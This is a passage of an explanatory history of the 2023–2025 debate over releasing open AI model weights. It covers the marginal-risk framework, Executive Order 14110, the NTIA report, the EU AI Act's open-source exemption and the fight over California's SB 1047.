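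Researchers have a more direct case for open weights. They cannot repeat an experiment on a closed model after its developer has retired it, and they need the weights to study how a model works internally. Safeguards also hinder some legitimate work, such as simulating online behaviour that includes toxic speech. But tracing the source of a model's biases requires the training data too, which few open developers publish. Journalists and auditors can test an open model thoroughly, but the weights do not show how the developer treated its workers or what people are using the model for.

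Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody had measured most of the economic benefits of open models, so the evidence for the models' advantages was about as limited as the evidence for their dangers.

The two groups agreed on most of the facts. Both accepted that release is irreversible and that users can remove safeguards. Peter Cihon of GitHub and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who helped write the defence of openness, had given feedback on the case for restriction. The groups disagreed mainly about the burden of proof. Seger and colleagues thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues wanted researchers to show a significant additional risk before governments restricted anything. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when one can correct a mistake afterwards, so it is unusually ill-suited to published weights. But almost any new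 technology might turn out to be dangerous, and always assuming the worst would have prevented the release of many useful models that did little harm.

### Working out the marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues call this additional risk the marginal risk. It is the amount by which open models increase the danger to society compared with closed models or with older technology, such as a web search. A chatbot that explains how a virus spreads adds little if Wikipedia explains it too. They propose six steps for assessing a given kind of misuse, and they work through the example of software that automatically finds security flaws in other software:

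1. Identify the threat and the people behind it. Here an attacker uses a model to find flaws to exploit. The attacker may be a lone hacker, a small group or a government.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Hackers have long used "fuzzers", which feed a program strange inputs until it fails, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. They also have a natural advantage, since they need only one flaw and the defender has to close them all.
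3. Describe the existing defences. Organizations protect themselves in several layers, search their own code with the same tools, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used one for this purpose. A closed model would not clearly be safer, because its developer would struggle to tell an attacker from a security tester.
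5. Consider how easily people could defend against any new risk. Defenders can use language models too, and researchers had already used them to extend a popular fuzzer. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models will not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

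They conclude that the marginal risk was low. This was a reasonable judgement for early 2024, when models were not very good at the task, but it depends heavily on the last assumption. People who worry about future models think the balance might change dramatically, and the framework cannot be used to predict whether it will.

The method does not always favour openness. For fake sexual images of real people, Kapoor and colleagues find a considerable marginal risk. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular women, the models could run on a phone, and victims had few good defences. Kapoor and colleagues also apply the six steps to seven published studies of misuse and find six incomplete, though they add that an incomplete study may still be right. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically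 with such baselines.

Biological weapons were the hardest case for defenders of open weights. In 2023 Anthropic reported that a model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology more than the internet alone could. The company thought the effect was probably small at the time but might become serious within two or three years. Kapoor and colleagues point to two studies from early 2024, by the RAND Corporation and OpenAI, which found that access to a language model gave no significant advantage over the internet. With 100 participants, OpenAI's study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The findings are compatible with Anthropic's warning, which was about later models.

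Kapoor and colleagues say their framework provides only part of what a decision about release requires. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They also set aside the possibility of AI escaping human control, which was the main concern of many signatories of the spring 2023 letters.

### Llama 2 and the letters of autumn 2023

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, this time letting almost anyone download the model and use it commercially. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, and the licence barred people from using the model's output to train other language models. Because of these restrictions, the Open Source Initiative objected when Meta called the model open source. Seger and colleagues note that the description brought Meta a good reputation, and that a developer can easily build outsiders'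 improvements into its own products.

Meta could afford to give its models away because it made its money from advertising. OpenAI needed to sell access to its models, and a good free alternative made that harder. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained in July 2024 that he also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as Meta's apps depended on Apple's phones. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, supported openness out of conviction. He had argued for open research for years and thought the fear that AI would cause human extinction was absurd.

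The British government opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 November. The day before, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on safety and openness. Its signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones, and that tight control by a few companies would itself be dangerous. They wanted governments to encourage openness to support independent research, public scrutiny and new competitors. More than 70 people signed at first, including LeCun and Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur.

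On 3 November 2023 a group of investors, founders and researchers, including Marc Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, LeCun and Arthur Mensch, who ran the French start-up Mistral, wrote to President Biden about the executive order on AI that he had signed four days earlier. They complained that the order defined the models it covered too broadly, partly by their number of parameters. They also argued, in line with Andreessen's theory of bootleggers, that it would burden small companies and open-source developers with duties that only the largest companies could afford.

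A month later IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, which had more than 50 founding members, including AMD, Intel, Oracle, Hugging Face, NASA and several universities. The members promised to develop shared tools and tests for open models and to make the case for openness to policymakers. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic did not join. IBM's representative had already opposed a licensing agency at the Senate hearing in May. IBM owned Red Hat, which sells support for free software, and hoped to sell similar services for free models. AMD and Intel, which sold chips, stood to gain if more organizations ran their own models.

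The members of this coalition wanted openness for different reasons. The academics needed models they could examine, and few universities could afford to train a large one. Their interest was professional, which differs from a shareholder's. EleutherAI, a non-profit, existed to publish models. Mozilla had promoted open software for 25 years, but it had also founded an AI start-up that spring. Hugging Face earned money from the use of the models it hosted. Five weeks after the letter to Biden, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it had led an investment of about €385 million in Mistral. But it also held shares in OpenAI, so a victory for open models would not have helped all of its investments.

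Supporters of restriction also had financial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to closed models, and a rule against publishing weights would have removed their cheapest competitors. The Centre for the Governance of AI received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Most of the organizations involved on both sides had some financial link of this kind. These links are little guide to the quality of the arguments, and the most careful arguments came from researchers with the least commercial interest.

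### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October, before Mozilla's statement and the investors' letter, so neither could have influenced its text. The order covers subjects from immigration to discrimination, but two parts matter most here.

The first is a duty to report. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models" had to tell the government about their training plans, their safety test results, who possessed the weights and how they protected them from theft. The order defines such a model as a broadly trained one with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its three examples of these tasks are helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws on a large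 scale, and evading human control. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards, which makes sense if users can remove them.

Until the Commerce Department wrote a more precise definition, the duty applied to any model whose training had used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster with exactly that capacity would take about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations.

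The investors had a point about the parameter count, since the largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters. But parameter count was only one part of the definition, and the interim threshold was far above the computation used to train any open model. Llama 2 trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10^23, operations. The threshold was about 120 times higher. A company that crossed it had to file reports but could still publish its model. The risk to open developers was that the Commerce Department might later choose a much lower threshold, or that reporting might lead to restrictions.

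The order left the question of restrictions to a study, giving the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on the benefits and risks of powerful models with widely available weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that the reporting duty lasted until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

### The NTIA report

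The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and the internet, conducted the study. It received 332 comments and published its conclusions on 30 July 2024 in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

NTIA considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to conclude that they would never be justified. It therefore advised the government to keep the option of restricting certain classes of model later. Its press release was considerably more favourable to open weights than its analysis, and announced that NTIA was "embracing openness".

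NTIA judged the evidence by marginal risk, the risk that open models add to existing risks. Researchers from Princeton and Stanford had promoted this test since a workshop in September 2023. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* describes the workshop as the basis for a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, in which Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues urged policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk. Most people who commented to NTIA on the subject agreed with this approach. The academics probably did more to shape the report than the investors did, although companies were making similar arguments and nobody can cleanly separate the two influences.

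NTIA counted a risk from open models as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, smaller AI models and other technology. To justify restricting a future model's weights, the model also had to be more dangerous than the open models already available. This condition is sensible because banning a new model achieves little if people can download an equivalent, but it can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each new open model raises the yearly probability of some attack by 0.2 percentage points over its predecessor, no single release looks alarming, but ten of them raise the probability by two percentage points. NTIA did warn that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to release another.

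NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, offered more help with biological or chemical weapons than the internet did. It considered the additional risk of cyberattacks unclear. The agency acknowledged that the main difficulty with its recommendation was that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous model had been released.

NTIA's best answer was to watch the leading closed models, because open ones tended to match them within months or years. If a closed model turned out to be good at designing pathogens, the government would know what to expect from open models and have some time to act. It would need staff and expertise for this, and NTIA acknowledged that it did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks. The plan also works less well as the gap between closed and open models shrinks, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling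 Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it has since narrowed considerably.

Supporters of openness welcomed the report. On the day it appeared, the Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, published *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024). The United States had no restrictions on weights to remove, so in practice the report left the law unchanged.

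### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The European Union was writing a binding law, the AI Act. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and had organized it around particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models. Its version exempted many open-source AI components but expressly excluded foundation models from that exemption, so Llama 2 would have faced the same duties as GPT-4.

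In July, Hugging Face, GitHub, EleutherAI, Creative Commons and other open-source organizations had already published a joint paper asking for lighter rules for open developers. Mistral, which three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers had founded that spring, had better connections. Cédric O, the French minister for digital affairs until 2022, was one of its advisers and shareholders, and he warned that the law could kill the company. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes President Macron as openly lobbying for exemptions that would help companies like Mistral.

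In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed dropping the legal duties for foundation models and relying on codes of conduct, initially without penalties. Each government wanted a domestic AI industry, and Germany had a candidate in Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg start-up. The proposal would have helped closed developers as much as open ones, so it was only partly a defence of open weights.

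They did not get what they asked for. In December 2023 the negotiators reached a deal that kept legal duties for all general-purpose models and added heavier ones for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can add models below this threshold. Chun and colleagues report that the threshold was a compromise between 10^24 and 10^26. At the time of the deal, probably only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were above it.

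Open models below that threshold received a partial exemption. The table shows which duties apply to the developer of a general-purpose model that qualifies as open:

| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
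| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Does not apply to any model in this group | Applies |

To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The developer must not charge for the model, though putting it on a public website does not count as making money from it. A separate clause exempts open-source AI systems (finished applications rather than models) unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans or have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. A hospital that builds a high-risk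 diagnostic tool on an open model therefore gets no exemption for the tool.

The exemption is narrower than the publicity around it suggested. It removes paperwork that a small developer might find expensive, but keeps the duties about copyright and training data, which many developers disliked most. It also excludes models with systemic risk, which are the focus of the safety argument, so open models in that category have the same duties as closed ones. Those duties allow publication but are awkward for a developer that cannot monitor or recall its model.

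Meta gained little from the open-source exemption. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission explained that a licence does not qualify if it imposes conditions on companies above a certain number of users, as Llama's does. The largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had in any case taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, nearly four times the European threshold but less than half the American one.

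Pressure from Mistral and the three governments probably helped extend the exemption to general-purpose models, an extension Parliament had refused in June. It is harder to establish how much that pressure contributed, because the open-source organizations were asking for similar relief and the negotiators had been discussing lighter duties for smaller models since October. In February 2024, less than three months after the deal, Mistral released its most capable model, Mistral Large, without the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft to sell access to it. Several members of the European Parliament complained that they had been misled about what they were protecting.

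## The fight over California's SB 1047, 2024

At the start of 2024, no American law stopped a company from releasing a dangerous AI model. Biden's executive order required some developers to file reports, and the Commerce Department was still studying whether the government should do more. On 7 February Scott Wiener, a Democratic California state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic risks and forbidden them to release a model if the risk was unreasonable.

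Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped draft and promote it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the political arm of the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction), Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth organization. Governor Gavin Newsom later said that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, so a state law would have worked almost like a national one.

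### What the final text required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned copy of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning alone took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) stated that no models this large were yet known to exist. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) expected developers to pass 10^26 operations within a year.

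The bill targeted "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model commits with little human supervision; or comparable disasters. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion resembled the marginal-risk test that defenders of open models were promoting at the time.

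The company that trains a covered model has these duties:

- Before training, it must protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it can shut down every copy it controls, and write a safety protocol explaining how it will test the model and when it would shut it down. It must publish the protocol, though it may leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public. The state's attorney general can ask to see the full version.
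- Before release, it must test whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remains, it may not release the model.
- Every year, a senior officer must sign a statement of compliance. From 2026 the company must also hire an independent auditor every year. It has 72 hours to report a safety incident.
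- It may not punish employees, contractors or unpaid advisers for telling the authorities about a violation or a dangerous model, even a model too small for the rest of the bill to apply.

The attorney general could sue a company that broke these rules, but could seek penalties only if the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeated violation. For any covered model, these maximums were at least $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages and issue injunctions.

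The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summarizes most of the bill's duties as having a policy, telling the public what it is and following it. That is a fair description, but the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk is much stricter. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in American negligence cases, and a court applying it under the bill would have compared a developer's protocol with those of its competitors. This would have helped companies that were already careful, but it would have set a low standard if the whole industry was careless.

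SB 1047's shutdown duty covers only models that developers directly control, but its duty of care also extends to copies that other people have modified, which matters a great deal to a company that publishes its weights. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes both the liability and the shutdown duty as limited to models under developers' direct control, which is right only for the shutdown duty.

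### What the amendments removed

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) lists ten amended versions between 20 March and 22 August. The early ones were considerably harsher. The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set no minimum cost for a covered model. It also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so more models would have qualified as training methods improved. It would have created a Frontier Model Division to issue safety standards, charge fees and receive annual certificates that company officers signed under penalty of perjury.

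By mid-June Wiener had added the $100 million minimum. The Assembly's privacy committee then removed an exemption for developers who could certify that their model was almost certainly harmless, and added outside audits from 2028. The largest group of changes came in August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*:

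- The penalty of perjury disappeared, and the certificates became ordinary statements of compliance.
- The Frontier Model Division disappeared too. An existing state agency took over its main tasks, under a board of nine members.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, where they had previously had to provide "reasonable assurance" that it would not happen.
- Civil penalties became available only after actual harm or an imminent threat.
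- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model had no duties at all, and no agency could change that figure.
- Developers and cloud companies no longer had to publish uniform prices.

Some changes strengthened the bill. They required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, and moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026. Chun and colleagues write that the amendments removed cloud companies' duty to identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model, but the final text still includes it.

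Calvin says the August changes followed conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Several of the changes match requests Anthropic made in July. Critics of the bill therefore changed it substantially before it reached Newsom.

### A start-up fine-tunes a Llama model

Suppose Meta had released the weights of a Llama model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and a start-up then spent $2 million on computing to fine-tune it for legal work. The example needs a model this large because the largest Llama of 2024 was below the threshold, so the bill's final text would have imposed no duties on anyone.

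At $100 million for 10^26 operations, $2 million buys about 2 × 10^24 operations. That is a fifteenth of the number that would turn the fine-tuned model into a new covered model. The table compares the two versions of the bill:

| Duty | Version of 16 April | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety protocol and test the original model | Meta | Meta |
| Guard against critical harm from the start-up's version | Meta | Probably Meta |
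| Set safety requirements for companies that modify the model | Meta | Nobody |
| Be able to shut down the start-up's copy | Unclear, possibly Meta | Nobody |
| Certify compliance under penalty of perjury | Meta | Nobody (Meta signs an ordinary statement) |
| Report safety incidents | Meta, possibly also the start-up | Meta |
| Publish uniform prices | Meta and possibly the start-up, if they sell access | Nobody |

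It is uncertain whether the April version of SB 1047 covered a start-up that fine-tuned another company's model. That version defined a developer as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model. The definition excluded application developers who use other companies' models, but a start-up that fine-tunes one may or may not count as an application developer. Most of the duties expressly exempted modified copies of someone else's model, but those on incidents and prices did not. A small company could reasonably have wanted a lawyer's opinion in April, but it no longer needed one by late August.

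Meta's position is less clear. The final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) gives the same interpretation. Under a literal reading, the start-up's $2 million version is neither a covered model nor a covered model derivative, so Meta's duties concerning derivatives would not apply to it. The version that Foley & Lardner described in July had no such minimum, so the August amendments probably created this gap by accident.

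It would probably not have saved Meta from liability. When testing the model, the company would still have had to consider what other people might do to it, and harm would have counted if the original model had materially enabled it. But removing a model's safeguards usually costs far less than $10 million, so the unclear wording concerned the most likely kind of misuse.

### The opponents

Investors and small companies led the early opposition. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill's thresholds were arbitrary and would burden start-ups. It set up a website that helped visitors send protest letters to legislators, and hired a lobbyist who was an old friend of Newsom's. In June, Y Combinator and well over 100 start-up founders wrote to Wiener with similar complaints. Most of the companies these investors backed built products on other people's models, and free models kept their costs down.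 But Andreessen Horowitz also owned shares in companies that might train covered models, including OpenAI, Mistral and Musk's xAI.

Meta told Wiener in June that under the bill, anyone who published a model's weights would face intolerable liability for what strangers did with them. Meta had the most obvious reason to object, since it intended to keep publishing larger models. Google and the AI Alliance also opposed the bill. The Assembly's privacy committee lists three trade associations as opponents too, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.

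OpenAI came out against the bill late, in a letter to Wiener that became public on 21 August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security. He warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. An appendix by Chun and colleagues mistakenly lists OpenAI among the supporters, perhaps because the company supported a different Californian bill that month, on labelling AI-generated content. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) correctly lists OpenAI as an opponent, with Google and Meta. The appendix also wrongly calls Nancy Pelosi a senator and gives Wiener's first name as Anthony.

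SB 1047 did not require licences, unlike the federal scheme Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023, and OpenAI had already voluntarily promised to do most of what it required. Kwon's preference for federal rules is consistent with Altman's proposal, but Congress was not close to adopting any, so in practice OpenAI was defending the absence of binding rules. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once lawmakers were considering it.

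Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom journalists often call the "godmother of AI", attacked the bill in a Fortune article on 6 August. She argued that it would punish developers for other people's misuse, discourage open models and harm universities that depend on them. Fortune (2024) reports that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Andreessen Horowitz was one of its main investors. Li had campaigned for years for public computing resources, so her concern for academic research was probably sincere, but she also had a financial tie to the bill's most active opponent.

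On 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill. They thought it concentrated on hypothetical disasters and neglected harms already happening, such as discrimination and deepfakes. They also said that federal experts had not yet written the testing standards developers would need. The next day, Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, also opposed it. Their opposition gave Newsom support within his own party for a veto, which the companies could not provide.

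### Prison, start-ups and open models

The most alarming claim was that developers could go to prison. Y Combinator's letter suggested that this could happen if they failed to foresee how others would misuse their models. Wiener replied in a letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July that this was false, because perjury means knowingly lying under oath, not making an honest mistake. He was right about the law, but the April version did ask officers to certify things that nobody could know with confidence, so they had some reason to be nervous about signing. The August amendments resolved the issue by removing the penalty of perjury, although, as Calvin notes, existing law on submitting false documents to the state would still have applied.

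Opponents also said the bill would harm start-ups. Wiener answered that it applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, which hardly any start-up could afford. This answer is convincing for the final text, but the early versions had no minimum cost and gave start-ups more reason to worry. If the price of computing halved every two years, the cost of training with 10^26 operations would fall from $100 million to $12.5 million in six years. Many more companies could then afford it, and the early versions would have covered them all.

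Start-ups with no duties under the bill still faced an indirect risk, because they would suffer if Meta stopped publishing its best models. The claim about start-ups therefore depends largely on how the bill would have affected open models.

The opponents had their strongest case here, but they often made it badly by saying that the bill required a "kill switch" in every copy of an open model. The April definition of a shutdown could be read that way, because it covered copies in the possession of "a person" without saying which person. By 18 June the privacy committee was assuring open-source developers that the duty applied only to models a company itself controlled, but Li repeated the complaint seven weeks later. The final text made that limit explicit.

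The duty of care was a more serious problem. Since a developer cannot recall published weights, it would have had to be confident beforehand that no modified copy would pose an unreasonable risk. No court had decided what "unreasonable risk" meant for an AI model, and a cautious lawyer might well have advised Meta to keep its largest models private. Wiener could point out that the bill exempted every existing open model, and that a developer was liable only if its own model had materially enabled the harm. The bill would therefore have made publishing the largest models legally riskier than selling access to them, but it would not have ended open models. Whether this is a defect depends on how dangerous those models are, since the bill was meant to prevent the publication of any future model that could give real help to someone building a biological weapon.

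OpenAI's argument for leaving the matter to Congress has some merit, because fifty different state laws would be expensive to follow and national security is a federal responsibility. Wiener replied that he would also prefer a federal law but did not expect Congress to pass one, and that OpenAI's letter had not criticized any provision of the bill. He also pointed out that companies could not avoid the bill by moving their headquarters out of California, because it applied to anyone who did business there. Wiener's arguments were stronger, and the bill also gave way to any conflicting federal law, so Congress could have replaced it at any time.

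### Supporters and Anthropic's two letters

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Hinton calls the bill a "very sensible approach" and says that legislation needs "real teeth". In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Newsom to sign it, some of them against their employers' position.

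Musk announced his support for the bill on 26 August, although xAI was likely to train a covered model soon. Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in xAI three months earlier, opposed the bill. Another supporter, Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tested AI systems for security flaws and might have gained customers from the bill. He gave up his stake after critics pointed this out.

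Anthropic's position changed during the summer. In a letter of 23 July, it offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. The company wanted the state to punish developers whose carelessness led to a catastrophe rather than tell them in advance how to prevent one. It asked him to remove the Frontier Model Division and any penalties imposed before harm had occurred. The August amendments gave it much of this, though the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction before anyone was hurt. On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but he said the company was not certain of this and did not ask Newsom to sign it.

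Anthropic had published its own safety policy in September 2023, so a law requiring one would have burdened it less than a competitor that had none. But OpenAI and Google had published comparable policies by mid-2024 and still opposed the bill, so having a policy was evidently not enough to make a company want a legal duty to follow it.

### Votes and polls

The bill passed easily at first. Plural Policy records votes of 9–0 and 11–0 in two Senate committees in April, and the full Senate approved the bill 32–1 in May. According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article, the Assembly passed the final version 48–16 on 28 August and the Senate accepted it 30–9 the next day. FastDemocracy also counts 48 Assembly votes in favour. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the Assembly vote as 41–9, probably an early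 count from before absent members added their votes. Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine while the bill was becoming milder, which suggests that the campaign had an effect, though not enough to defeat the bill there.

Both sides claimed public opinion. Wiener's office wrote of "overwhelming, bipartisan support" in the polls, but gave no figures. The results depended heavily on the question:

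- The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, described a law that would require safety tests for advanced AI and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. In late August, 70% of the Californians it asked supported the bill and 13% opposed it.
- David Binder Research, polling for the Center for AI Safety, asked about requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks, and found 77% in favour.
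- The California Chamber of Commerce described a new state agency that would decide how companies could develop AI models. Its question said that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not carry out orders from "state bureaucrats", and that some people expected companies and jobs to leave California. It found 28% in favour and 46% against.

The Chamber's question misdescribed the bill. Under SB 1047, the state could issue guidance and revise the thresholds, but it could not decide how companies developed their models, and a start-up that spent less than $100 million on training could not be fined. The supporters' questions were more accurate but mentioned no drawbacks, and few people object to safety tests when they hear of none. Support differed by 42 percentage points between the Policy Institute's poll and the Chamber's. Most respondents had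 probably never heard of the bill, so the polls are better evidence that people like the idea of safety testing than that they wanted SB 1047.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objects most prominently to the thresholds, arguing that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models may prove just as dangerous. He had a point, especially about biology, since SB 1047 had no equivalent of the lower threshold in Biden's order for models trained mainly on biological data. But this is a reason to regulate some small models as well, and hardly a reason to leave the large ones alone. Opponents had also called the thresholds arbitrary, but they feared that the bill would reach small companies, while Newsom complained that it would not.

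Newsom also says that the bill ignores whether people use a model in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Andreessen Horowitz had made the same argument against SB 1047, and IBM had made a similar one at the Senate hearing in 2023. Regulating by use is sensible for software that screens job applicants or patients, but it works poorly for the dangers in this bill, because someone planning a biological attack would not disclose that purpose. Newsom's claim that the bill imposes strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system is misleading, because a company would have tested its model for critical harm and written one protocol regardless of how customers used the model.

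Newsom also wanted rules based on science and an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do, and he mentioned the guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing. Li and the members of Congress had made similar objections. Wiener called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Their support carries some weight, but it doesn't measure the risk. A better answer is that only developers could test a model before its release, and the bill would have produced much of the missing evidence by making them do so and keep the results.

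Newsom asked for a framework that could keep pace with the technology. Under the bill, a state agency would have revised the thresholds for computing operations every year from 2027. Only the minimum costs were fixed, and Wiener had barred the agency from changing them largely to reassure start-ups and open-source developers. Newsom was therefore objecting in part to a concession that the bill's critics had won.

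Like the bill's opponents, Newsom warns of harm to innovation, but he does not estimate how much. He rejects two of their other arguments, that there is no problem to solve and that California should leave national security to Washington. He writes that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress does not act. Leaving the issue to Washington was OpenAI's main argument and an important one for the Democrats in Congress who opposed the bill.

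Newsom's veto message does not mention prison, start-ups or open models, the subjects of the loudest complaints, so it is weak evidence that those complaints persuaded him. Twelve days earlier, however, he had told a technology conference in San Francisco that he was worried about a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. After the veto he asked Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, to help lead a group of experts who would propose new guardrails. This suggests that he trusted the opponents' judgement more than he acknowledged in the message.

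It is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed to the veto. Newsom vetoes roughly one bill in six in an ordinary year, and he was not hostile to AI regulation in general. Chun and colleagues count 17 AI bills he signed in the preceding month. But SB 1047 was the one the largest developers and their investors had fought hardest. Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised its objections while the legislature could still change the bill, which Newsom would have had good reason to do if his concerns had been mainly about its design. The campaign was probably decisive, and the prominent Democrats who joined it probably mattered at least as much as the companies.

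The legislature did not try to override the veto. An override required two-thirds of each house, which in the Assembly meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had received. California legislators had not overridden a governor since 1979. In 2025 Wiener introduced a narrower bill, based mainly on disclosure, which Newsom signed.

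## Venture investors enter party politics and federal policy reverses, December 2023 to July 2025

Andreessen Horowitz decided to spend money on elections before Wiener introduced SB 1047. On 14 December 2023, six weeks after the firm's founders signed the investors' letter to Biden, Ben Horowitz announced that it would support political candidates for the first time. In *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) described the partners as "non-partisan, one issue voters" who would back anyone who favoured an optimistic future for technology and oppose anyone who wanted to "choke off" important technologies.

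He wrote that AI should obey the law but that the government should not regulate "math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are floating-point operations, the arithmetic that a compute threshold counts, so he was rejecting the method Biden's order had just used. He also wanted clear rules for cryptocurrency, in which the firm had invested billions of dollars.

### The Little Tech Agenda

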